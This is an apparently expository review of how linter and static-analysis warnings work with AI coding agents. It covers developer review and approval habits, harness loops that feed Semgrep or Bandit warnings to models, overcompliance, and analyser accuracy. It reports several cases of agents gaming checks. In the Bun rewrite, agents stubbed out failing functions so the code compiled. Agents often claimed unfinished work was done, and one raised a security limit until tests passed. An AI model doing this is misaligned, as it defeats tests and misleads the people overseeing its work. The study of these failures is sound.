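That supports the view that old warnings can often wait. However, Ayewah and Pugh's explanation amounts to a survivor effect, in which Google's engineers had already fixed most of the serious problems, and most of the remaining ones had never caused a noticeable failure. The same warning is more useful on new code, because nobody yet knows whether the problem is harmless, and fixing it immediately takes less work than tracing a crash later.

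Security weaknesses often cause no noticeable failure. If a notes app uses ECB mode, years of use without problems don't make its encryption safer. A lack of complaints is therefore much better evidence that a possible crash is harmless than that a security smell is harmless.

The developer who decides whether to act on a warning may also not be the person harmed by ignoring it. If the app leaks a user's notes, most of *H* falls on the user, while *c* and *f* fall on the developer. A developer who counts only their own time will ignore some warnings that are worth fixing when the harm to users is counted too.

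## Who reads code written by AI

A warning about code written by an agent can change a developer's behaviour only if the developer looks at the code, or at least at the warning. This applies to more and more code as the use of agents grows. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which the share of developers using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

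### What developers say they check

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked about code review, which means reading what the agent wrote, and action approval, which means deciding whether the agent may take a step such as running a command, opening a file of passwords or connecting to the internet. Many agents ask permission before such a step because it can do damage that never shows up in the code.

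About half of the respondents (105 of 202) said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Of those 105, 64 (61%) also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 of the other 97 respondents (67%). That difference could easily be due to chance, so respondents who read code carefully don't seem more likely to read commands carefully.

"At least one type" is a loose measure, because the survey listed seven types of action and nobody needs to study every routine command. For individual types, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and other connected services. Surprisingly, 70% of people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after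 the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

Even for code, reviewing "carefully" probably doesn't mean reading every line. In the same survey, 140 of 202 people agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. At least 42 of them must also have said that they review most or all of the code carefully. Half of all respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

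Half (51%) also found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` is an example. A linter would help, but only 38% said they relied on automated tests or the automatic checks that run on each change, where many projects run their linters.

The respondents were volunteers, most of whom could claim a small payment. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and submissions with other problems. Respondents may also have described themselves as more careful than they are.

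### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the company's records of how people supervise Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the rise may occur simply because people who see every command before it runs can refuse it then and have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool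 enough to keep using it, so the figures don't show that individual users changed their habits.

Users stepped in for similar reasons in the survey and the logs. In the survey, 65% said they had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. In the logs, the most common reason for an interruption was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was about security. Users watch their agents mainly to keep them on the requested task, but an agent can complete that task as asked and still use an insecure encryption mode such as ECB.

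The logs can't confirm or refute what people say about reading code. A user who approves every action automatically may still read all the changes at the end, and a user who never interrupts may or may not have been reading.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested attention more directly. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

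The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed. Having a person at the prompt as well as the check would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only slightly, from 937 to 943.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the habituation that researchers have suspected but not measured for linter warnings. The testers could also have reasonably learned to expect harmless commands, because nearly every earlier prompt had been harmless. Or the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

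Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not harm them, and people are probably more careful with their own files. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the survey. For any one type of action, no more than 36% of Wu and colleagues' respondents admitted to often approving it without close review, whereas 86% of the testers approved a command that should have alarmed them. The people and tasks differed, but self-reports of careful approval deserve some scepticism.

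In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless and ought to be approved, so that figure alone proves little. But when the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject it because they want something else rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they evidently read it. A plan needs only one decision and is written in ordinary language, while there can be dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. A team that wants a person to consider a security question may do better to raise it in the plan than in one of many permission prompts.

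### Misplaced confidence

Reading the code doesn't help much if the reader wrongly believes it is safe. The best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment that predates coding agents (Perry et al., 2023). People with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

The assistant used an early model, so the experiment is a poor guide to how secure AI-written code is now. Other experiments disagreed even at the time, and *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as mixed on whether assistants make people's code more or less secure. The finding about confidence may hold up better, because it concerns people's judgement rather than the quality of one model.

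Similar evidence about speed comes from a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues. Experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, when they had in fact taken 19% longer. Newer tools may well save time, but these developers misjudged work they had just finished and knew well. A hidden weakness in unfamiliar code is harder to judge than how long a task took.

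In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A developer who relies on the agent's confident summary of a change has no reason to look for a weak cipher.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

GitHub's public records are the closest thing to a log of who looked at the code. Developers on GitHub usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the project. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed pull requests written by agents and by people. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

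Linter warnings shown during code review work partly because a second person is involved. A developer who is the only reviewer of an agent's change can dismiss a warning without explaining the decision to anyone.

More encouragingly, the share of agents' merged pull requests that received no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results can change with how review is counted. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers became less thorough over time, approving more and commenting less. Review could have become both more common and less thorough if more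 projects now require it and each review involves less work.

A recorded review also doesn't prove that anyone read the code closely. One way to check is to see whether reviewers stop changes that a linter would flag. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) studied 675 security-related pull requests by five agents. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change and counted the new warnings. They found at least one in 104 pull requests (15.4%).

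| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new Semgrep warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages that Rabbi and colleagues give for each agent. Changes with a warning were about as common among the merged pull requests as among the rejected ones, so maintainers mostly rejected changes for reasons other than what Semgrep had flagged, often inactivity or missing tests.

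This doesn't prove that reviewers let 51 vulnerabilities through, because Rabbi and colleagues did not check whether the warnings were correct. A reviewer who merged a change despite a false positive made the right decision. Semgrep also misses many real problems. The researchers did not run the same test on human-written pull requests, so the 15.4% can't be used to judge whether agents are worse than people. Many of the projects may not use Semgrep, in which case their reviewers never saw these warnings. That would fit the result, since one of the most common problems in the sample, a change that could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, is hard to notice by eye.

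A few pull requests can also account for most of the warnings. The most common type concerned inefficient regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns that can freeze a program on certain inputs. Semgrep reported 306 of these, and 289 were in rejected pull requests by one agent, Copilot. Comparing only the number of warnings would therefore give the misleading impression that reviewers were excellent at catching them.

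Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found that maintainers took longer over agents' security-related pull requests than over their other ones, and merged fewer of them. Rejection depended more on how complex and wordy a pull request was than on whether it was explicitly about security. So maintainers seem to be more cautious about security, but they may not be reacting to the weaknesses themselves.

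The two security studies are not independent, because both started from the same 33,596 pull requests. After checking by hand, Siddiq and colleagues counted 1,293 that concerned security, nearly twice as many as Rabbi and colleagues, who used a language model for that step.

### Reading a million lines in eleven days

Sometimes agents write code faster than even a careful reviewer could read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 he had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the finished change added 1,009,272. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and merged the result after 11 days.

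If one person had read every added line in those 11 days, working eight hours a day, the necessary speed would have been

$$\frac{1{,}009{,}272 \text{ lines}}{11 \times 8 \text{ hours}} \approx 11{,}500 \text{ lines per hour}$$

That is about three lines a second. Reading only as many lines as the original program contained would still have meant about 6,100 lines an hour. If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, the full change would take about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work and longer than Sumner had for the whole project.

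Sumner read "a lot of the code" beside the original but did not try to read all of it. He spent much of his time watching the agents' output for problems. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change and were told to find reasons it was wrong. Bun's test suite had more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the new version only when all the tests passed.

When Sumner found a problem, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. At one point, after he told the agents to get the program to compile, they began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors but also the functionality. He told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. A person can correct agents this way without reading most of the code, as long as they read enough to notice the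 pattern.

The Rust version of Bun introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. A linter could catch one of them. In Zig, a check written with Bun's `assert` runs in every version of the program. The agents translated it as `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of the version that users receive. One of these checks also performed a necessary step, adding a file to a list, so the users' version no longer added the file. The two lines look almost identical, and the code was correct in the version developers used for debugging. A rule that flags any `debug_assert!` whose contents change data would catch the mistake even in a million lines of code.

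Few projects are as well placed as Bun's translation to go without a full reading, because it could be checked against the original code and an unusually thorough set of tests. New features usually have few tests and no original to compare with. Sumner also had early access to a new model and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. His account is good evidence that one engineer can now take responsibility for far more code than they can read, but not that the results are usually as good.

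### More code, more warnings

He et al. measured how GitHub projects change when they start using Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in AI agent. They looked for projects that had added a Cursor settings file and took the file's date as the date of adoption. After excluding projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), they had 806 that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't.

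Simply comparing each project before and after adoption would be misleading, because projects grow and change anyway. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{Cursor}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

They applied this to logarithms, so the result is a percentage change. For example, if warnings rose by 43% in projects with Cursor and by 10% in the others, the effect would be a 30% increase (1.43/1.10 = 1.30). In practice, they fitted a model to all the months without Cursor, used it to predict what would have happened in each adopting project without Cursor, and compared the prediction with what did happen. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. Their trends before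 adoption were similar, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

Projects added roughly three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. SonarQube warnings rose by an average of 30%, a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. The researchers ran SonarQube themselves, so many of the developers had probably never seen the warnings.

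The increase in warnings could mean that Cursor's code was worse, or just that there was more of it. He et al. tested this with a second model that accounted for the size of the codebase. Size explained most of the growth in warnings, and using Cursor had no significant effect of its own. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7% to +6%, so a small effect in either direction is possible. Cursor still increased code complexity by about 9% after the adjustment for size.

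The result about warnings is less secure because He and colleagues, in describing their methods, also list lines of code among the control variables for the 30% estimate. If the estimate did control for lines of code, it already accounts for growth, and the two models give conflicting results on whether Cursor adds warnings beyond those that come with a larger codebase.

The data are also old for this field. A settings file shows only that someone tried Cursor, not how much of the code it wrote. Projects where Cursor's users made most of the changes had larger increases in warnings and complexity. Today's agents may write cleaner code, but they also write much more of it. If warnings per line stay about the same, a team that produces four times as much code will get about four times as many warnings, with the same number of people to read them.

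### When the developer did not write the line

Most of the evidence on linters comes from people who had written the code or were changing it. How far it applies to people who supervise agents must largely be inferred.

When an agent writes the code, the most obvious thing the developer loses is context. Facebook's programmers thought review-time warnings worked because the programmer who wrote the code still had it in mind. A warning about a line an agent wrote a minute ago is just as prompt, but the developer may never have had that code in mind. The warning could feel more like an entry in a list of warnings about a colleague's old work. The developer may also miss a highlight in the editor while looking at a chat window or another task. The list of changes is a more promising place for a warning, since 56% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they inspect it.

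Two of the experiments used unfamiliar code, with different results. Participants in the Cheetah experiment typically fixed a leak in about half a minute, whereas those in Johnson and colleagues' second experiment, where half of the warnings were false, struggled to tell which ones were real. Unfamiliarity may therefore be a bigger problem when readers must first decide whether to believe a warning. This is a guess, because neither experiment compared people's own code with code they had not written.

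It is also unclear whether developers will treat an agent's mistakes as their own. At the company Ljungberg and colleagues studied, programmers were far more likely to fix warnings on lines they had changed than on the surrounding lines. An agent's lines are part of the developer's change, though the developer didn't write them. The change is usually submitted under the developer's authority, and 46% of Wu and colleagues' respondents worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. That worry might lead developers to fix the warnings in an agent's code, or to avoid looking at it too closely.

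Repair, on the other hand, now takes much less of the developer's time, because the agent can do it. This lowers the threshold from the earlier calculation, the amount of expected harm above which a rule's warnings are worth acting on. Suppose an agent reduces the developer's time per fix from 30 minutes to 2, but unfamiliar code doubles the reading time from 5 minutes to 10. If half of the warnings are correct, the threshold falls from 40 minutes to 22, so more warnings are worth acting on. If only 5% are correct, it rises from 130 minutes to 202. Faster repair therefore adds more value to an accurate rule than to a noisy one, where most of the developer's time goes on reading false positives.

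Marcilio's success with ready-made fixes suggests that developers would accept such repairs when they are simple. But Bun's empty functions show that an agent can remove a warning without fixing the problem, and a developer who asks an agent to remove a security warning may not be able to tell whether the weakness is gone.

The effect of a growing number of warnings is the easiest to predict, because it lowers the fix rate even if developers behave exactly as before. Suppose a developer spends 100 minutes a week on warnings, at 5 minutes each, and fixes 70% of those they read. If there are 20 warnings a week, the developer reads them all and fixes 14. If an agent raises the number to 80, the developer still reads 20 and fixes 14, but the fix rate falls to 17.5% and the number left open each week rises from 6 to 66. To keep up, the team would have to show the developer only the most important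 warnings, or have the agent deal with some of them before a person sees the code.

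## Sending warnings to the model that writes the code

An agent can deal with warnings itself if its harness, the software that runs the model, passes the code to an analyser and adds any warnings to the model's next input. The model then rewrites the code, and the cycle repeats until the analyser gives no warnings or the harness reaches a set number of rounds.

An early version of this loop caught code that could not run at all. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave a coding agent an edit command that ran a linter after every change to a Python file. If the linter found a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the harness discarded the change, showed the model the error and the surrounding code, and prompted it to try again. With GPT-4 Turbo as its model, the agent solved 54 of 300 programming tasks (18%) with this check and 45 (15%) without it. The difference is small,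 but the check addressed a common problem, since 52% of the agent's runs on a larger set of tasks included at least one failed edit.

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) extended the check to JavaScript. *SWE-Edit* (2026) described giving coding agents a command line and a tool for replacing text in files as current best practice. An agent with a command line can run a linter itself.

Syntax errors suit this loop well, because the linter is nearly always right about them and the program can't run until the model fixes them. Security warnings are harder to handle because they may be wrong, and the program usually runs whether or not the model acts on them.

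### Repairing a finished program

The simplest way to use security warnings is to let the model finish a program and then scan it. In *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023) call their version Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP). The model writes a Python program and Bandit scans it. If Bandit raises a warning, the model reads the report and proposes several fixes. It then rewrites the program using each fix in turn, with several attempts at each, until Bandit finds nothing or the attempts run out. For a database query open to SQL injection, GPT-4 proposed keeping the user's input separate from the command, accepting only approved table names, or using a library that builds the queries.

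The researchers tried FDSP on 470 tasks based on questions from Stack Overflow. Bandit flagged 40.2% of GPT-4's first drafts and 7.4% of the programs after FDSP. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own code without an analyser, Bandit flagged 24.8%.

CodeQL, which was not used in the repairs, gave different results. It flagged 7.7% of the programs after FDSP and 8.7% after self-criticism. On two smaller sets of tasks, it flagged fewer of GPT-4's programs after a plain request to find and fix any security issue than after FDSP. CodeQL misses many weaknesses, so its results can't show which method is better, but Bandit's results were bound to favour a method that repeats repairs until Bandit reports no issues. Alrashedy and colleagues also did not test whether the repaired programs still worked.

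*PromSec* (2024) uses the analyser Bandit to score the code and determine when to stop revising it, but does not send the warnings to the language model. Instead, a neural network alters a graph of the program's structure, and the language model rewrites the code to match the new graph. The language model then writes a better prompt based on the improved code.

In a method called Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own program without an analyser, repeating this until it finds nothing more to criticise. Self-Refine is a good comparison for the other methods, because rewriting a program several times might improve it even without warnings.

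### Interrupting the model while it writes

All of these methods rewrite finished programs, often several times. A language model writes code a small piece at a time, so a harness can also stop it partway, change its input and let it continue. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods that do this, Comment and Steering. Both run Semgrep after every completed line, as long as the code so far is valid Python.

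Suppose the notes app has to import notes from an XML file, and the model writes:

```
# We will now read the imported notes
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET
```

Semgrep has a rule against Python's standard XML parser, which certain malicious files can exploit. With Comment, the harness then takes these steps:

1. Before the model starts, the harness tells it to write a comment beginning "We will now" before each block of code.
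2. When Semgrep raises a warning, the harness stops the model and deletes everything after the last such comment before the flagged line.
3. It adds a second comment, which begins "I will avoid this issue" and contains Semgrep's message.
4. The model continues from there.

If the method works, the new code might look like this:

```
# We will now read the imported notes
# I will avoid this issue: [Semgrep's message]
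import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET
```

The `defusedxml` library is a safer replacement for the standard parser. The model has to rewrite only the code after the comments, so it produces much less text than if it started again.

Steering puts the warning in the user's request instead of in the code. The harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds a note to the end of the request. The note contains the name of the rule, the type of weakness, Semgrep's message and a recommended fix. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the recommended fix for each Python rule before the experiment. The harness also tells the model writing the code to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

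If the same warning appears again in the next round, the harness deletes the whole program. This lets the model reverse an early decision, such as importing an unsuitable library, instead of continuing to build on it. The note holds at most two warnings, and the harness interrupts a program at most five times. If the warning remains after the fifth interruption, the model finishes the program with the analyser switched off.

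### Testing security independently

Lunghi and colleagues compared Comment and Steering with FDSP, PromSec, Self-Refine and no feedback. They ran FDSP both with Bandit, as in the original, and with Semgrep. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The main measure was the share of programs that both worked and were secure, and it did not use the analysers that guided the models.

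The three sets of tasks differ in how well the analysers' warnings match real problems:

- **SecEvalPlus** has 140 tasks, each with ordinary tests and security tests. Analysers rarely raise warnings on the solutions.
- **BaxBench** contains web server applications. Lunghi and colleagues used 84 of its Python tasks. A program counts as insecure if any of a set of real attacks on the running server succeeds.
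- **RiskyPy** has 73 tasks, which its makers selected because Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution. It is therefore the most favourable setting for these methods.

RiskyPy has no security tests, so another model, GPT-5.1, labelled the programs as secure or insecure. To check its labels, two software engineers independently labelled 50 programs. They agreed on only 33, mainly because one was stricter, and GPT-5.1's label matched theirs on 28 of those 33. GPT-5.1 was about as consistent as the engineers, but the security figures for RiskyPy are less reliable than those based on tests or attacks.

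### Gains on one set of tasks and losses on another

DeepSeek was the only model that clearly benefited from any of the methods. The table gives the percentage of its programs that both worked and were secure. The last column gives how much text DeepSeek wrote for RiskyPy, relative to how much it wrote without feedback.

| Method | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy | Text written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
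| No feedback | 31.4% | 38.9% | 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Self-Refine | 31.2% | 37.7% | 63.5% | 18.3 |
| FDSP (Bandit) | 31.2% | 2.4% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | 30.2% | 24.6% | 61.6% | 8.5 |
| PromSec | 29.3% | 38.1% | 44.7% | 24.1 |
| Comment | 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 34.8% | 28.6% | 64.4% | 1.7 |

On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share from 52.5% to 64.4%, or about nine more programs out of 73, a statistically significant improvement. The share of secure programs rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share of working programs fell from 96.3% to 82.2%.

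Self-Refine reached 63.5% without an analyser, less than one program in 73 behind Steering. Steering's main advantage was therefore that DeepSeek wrote about a tenth as much text. Its advantage in time was smaller because the harness had to run Semgrep after every line and restart the model after every interruption. Steering took 9.6 times as long as no feedback, compared with 18 times for Self-Refine.

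Comment did worse on RiskyPy than no feedback, but the difference could be due to chance. It gave the model only Semgrep's message, while Steering also recommended a fix. Programmers reading FixDroid's encryption warnings also seemed to need more than a message. Comment and Steering also differ in where they put the warning and how much code they delete, so the recommended fix may not explain the whole gap between their results.

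On SecEvalPlus, where the analysers had little to report, no method made a significant improvement. On BaxBench every significant change was for the worse.

Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any method on any of the three sets. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the larger model's share of secure programs from 42.0% to 56.6% but lowered its share of working programs from 82.6% to 62.6%, so the share that were both secure and working fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

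The type of repair helps explain the difference between the models. Semgrep warns about `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, because an attacker who controls the text can run their own commands. Removing `eval` from a calculator, for example, means writing new code to interpret the user's formulas. In 33 cases where this rule interrupted DeepSeek, the model made the program secure in 21 and broke none. The larger Qwen model made the program secure in only 2 of 63 cases and broke it in 23.

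Replacing the XML parser usually takes a one-line change. The larger Qwen model succeeded at this in 9 of 99 cases and broke 6, while DeepSeek succeeded in 30 and broke 2. Lunghi and colleagues recommend passing on only warnings with a simple, local fix, and only to a capable model. The larger Qwen model has about five times as many parameters as the smaller one and did little better, so size alone doesn't make a model capable. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from a different developer.

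### Overcompliance

The losses on BaxBench came mostly from one rule. A server program has to state the network address on which it accepts connections:

```
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)
```

A server that listens on `0.0.0.0` accepts connections from any network the machine is on. Semgrep warns about this address because a programmer may expose a server to the outside world by accident. But BaxBench runs each server in a container, an isolated environment on the test machine, and the tests connect from outside the container, so the task requires `0.0.0.0`. A model that follows the warning typically changes the address to one such as `127.0.0.1`, which accepts connections only from inside the container, so the tests can't reach the server.

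Lunghi and colleagues counted 83 cases in which Steering delivered this warning and the model's original program worked. The models removed the required setting in 79 of them, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. The researchers call this overcompliance. As a result, DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. FDSP with Bandit did more damage because it rewrote the address, which left DeepSeek with almost no working programs.

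These failures can look like better security. With Steering, attacks succeeded against 22.2% of DeepSeek's servers, down from 32.1%, but many of the other servers were unreachable.

The published count of broken programs is too low because Lunghi and colleagues label a case "did nothing" if the original program was already secure, even if the new version no longer works. As a result, only 38 cases involving the network address are labelled "broke", although the models removed the required setting in 79. The counts for `eval` and the XML parser use the same definitions, so they may also omit some broken programs.

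Models don't act on every warning. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that a program receives while running, and many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. How the warning is delivered also seems to matter. With Comment, DeepSeek's BaxBench programs worked as often as before and Semgrep flagged about as many of them, so the model apparently left most of the network addresses unchanged.

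Developers, by contrast, tend to leave many correct warnings unfixed. Ignoring a false warning leaves a working program intact, but obeying one can introduce a fault that may stay hidden until someone deploys the program. Telling the model to use its judgement was not enough on BaxBench, so Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing warnings that conflict with the task before the model sees them.

### How accurate the warnings are on AI-written code

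Overcompliance does more harm when false warnings are common, and on RiskyPy they were. In three runs of the 73 tasks without feedback, DeepSeek produced 211 working programs. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Insecure | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 96 | 115 | 211 |

The analysers flagged 90 of the 96 insecure programs, a recall of 93.8%. They also flagged 99 of the 115 secure ones, so their precision was only 47.6% (90/189). Since 45.5% of all 211 programs were insecure, a warning raised the estimated chance that a program was insecure by only about two percentage points. The absence of a warning was more informative, since only 6 of the 22 unflagged programs (27%) were insecure, though 22 is a small sample.

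On SecEvalPlus, by contrast, the analysers missed almost all of the insecure programs. Of DeepSeek's 347 working programs, 215 failed a security test, and the analysers flagged only 9 of those, a recall of 4.2%. Recall on the other two models' programs was 5.3% and 5.6%. Even if DeepSeek had repaired every flagged program perfectly, 206 of the 215 would have stayed insecure. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no recognisable pattern in the code, so a pattern-matching rule can't find them.

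Other evidence falls between these extremes. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), trained reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one particular weakness, and found it in 39%. Semgrep had a precision of 52% and a recall of 54%, compared with 67% and 34% for CodeQL. Warnings were therefore informative here, but each analyser missed many of the vulnerable programs.

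Semgrep rated 60% of the programs in that test secure, compared with 61% for the reviewers. The totals were close because Semgrep's false warnings and missed problems nearly cancelled out. An analyser can therefore estimate accurately how many programs are vulnerable and still be wrong about which ones are vulnerable.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports that six common analysers missed 88 of 90 flaws in AI-written code. Both authors are founders of the company whose tool identified the 90 flaws. Their results apply mainly to one type of flaw, in which a program multiplies two numbers to work out how much memory it needs, but reserves too little because the result is too large for the computer to store. The company's tool proves that some input would cause this, while ordinary analysers mostly look for other patterns.

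Blain and Noiseux also asked each model to review its own flawed programs, and the models recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable. That could help explain why Self-Refine did well without an analyser. But they included no secure programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly.

### Why a clean scan overstates security

The number of warnings left at the end of this loop is a misleading measure of whether the code is secure. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues compared four methods that pass on warnings (Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP) with giving no feedback, for each of the three models. The share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by between 12 and 48 percentage points, but the share that worked and were judged secure rose significantly in only 2.

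The small number of tasks doesn't explain this. If the methods had brought real improvements too small to detect, most of the other ten results should still have been positive, but seven were negative.

With Steering, DeepSeek's share of working programs without warnings rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, a gain of 47 points, while its share of working and secure programs rose by 12 points. One reason is that about half of the flagged programs were already secure, so removing the warning could not make them safer. The model can also remove the flagged pattern but leave the program open to attack in another way.

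The same problem affects any study that uses one analyser both to guide the model and to evaluate the result, as Alrashedy and colleagues did with Bandit. A team can evaluate the code more fairly by keeping some security tests hidden from the model. Using a different analyser for the evaluation helps somewhat, but Bandit and Semgrep share rules for several common patterns and often flag the same programs, so one is not a fully independent check on the other.

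Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found a related problem when a model repeatedly revises a program. After ten rounds of changes by GPT-4o, 43.7% of the programs had more vulnerabilities than at the start. When the harness rejected any change that added an analyser warning, the share of programs with hidden losses of security, such as a deleted check on user input, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%.

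Analysers miss such losses because their rules match dangerous code, and deleting a protective check may leave nothing for a rule to match. That explains why the analyser didn't help, but not why the hidden losses became more common. Chen and colleagues reduced the share to 2.1% by also keeping a list of each program's protective functions and rejecting changes that removed them.

### Deciding whether a warning deserves a fix

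The methods so far either fix every warning or rely on a sentence in the prompt to prevent harmful fixes. Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, make the decision a separate step. Their agent takes one SonarQube warning at a time and works in three stages:

1. **Judge the warning.** The agent reads the rule's documentation, the flagged code and any other code that uses it. It then answers three questions: whether the rule really applies, whether the developer might have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking anything.
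2. **Fix or suppress.** If the agent considers the warning correct, it changes the code, in several files if necessary. Otherwise it adds a comment that suppresses the warning.
3. **Check the change.** The harness builds the project, scans it again and runs its tests. It rejects the change if the build fails, the warning remains, a new warning appears or a test fails. The agent then sees what went wrong and tries again.

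In one project, SonarQube warned that a function called `compareNewerIsGreater` passed two values to another function in the wrong order. The agent looked up both functions and found that one was meant to return the opposite of the other. The order was deliberate, so the agent suppressed the warning. A harness that required a fix might have led the model to reverse the comparison.

Joos and colleagues tried the agent on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, using a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. It classified 304 as false. In all, 968 of its changes passed the build, scan and tests. On average, each warning took about four minutes and cost about 3 cents. One of the researchers inspected 291 cases, one for each rule, and considered the agent's response correct in 251 (86.3%).

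The agent misjudged 24 of those 291 warnings, and in 19 cases it suppressed a real problem. It suppressed 100 warnings in total, so about one suppression in five was a mistake. This is nearly the reverse of overcompliance. A wrong suppression hides a genuine warning from people who might have acted on it, though it doesn't break the program. Each suppression comment also silences every other warning on the same line. A team using such an agent could have a person review its suppressions, which are much quicker to read than code changes.

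Scanning the code again was an important check. If the harness had checked only that each project built, it would have accepted 123 changes that the full set of checks rejected. Leaving out only the tests would have let through 9 such changes, which suggests either that the agent rarely broke anything or that the tests rarely detected it.

We can conclude little about security from these results, because nearly 88% of the warnings concerned code smells and only 31 concerned security. Fixing a security warning can also conflict with passing the tests. In one of the 31 cases, SonarQube warned that a travel-planning program unpacked compressed files without a limit, so a small malicious file could expand until it overwhelmed the computer. The agent added a limit, but two tests failed because their files exceeded it, so the agent raised the limit until the tests passed. That may have been right,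 since the program has to accept legitimate files. But ordinary tests fail only when the limit is too low, so without a test that uses a malicious file, nothing stops the agent from setting it too high to be useful.

### Results for stronger models

Lunghi and colleagues did not test the strongest current models, and they studied single programs. An agent that can explore a project and run its tests might notice that a server had become unreachable.

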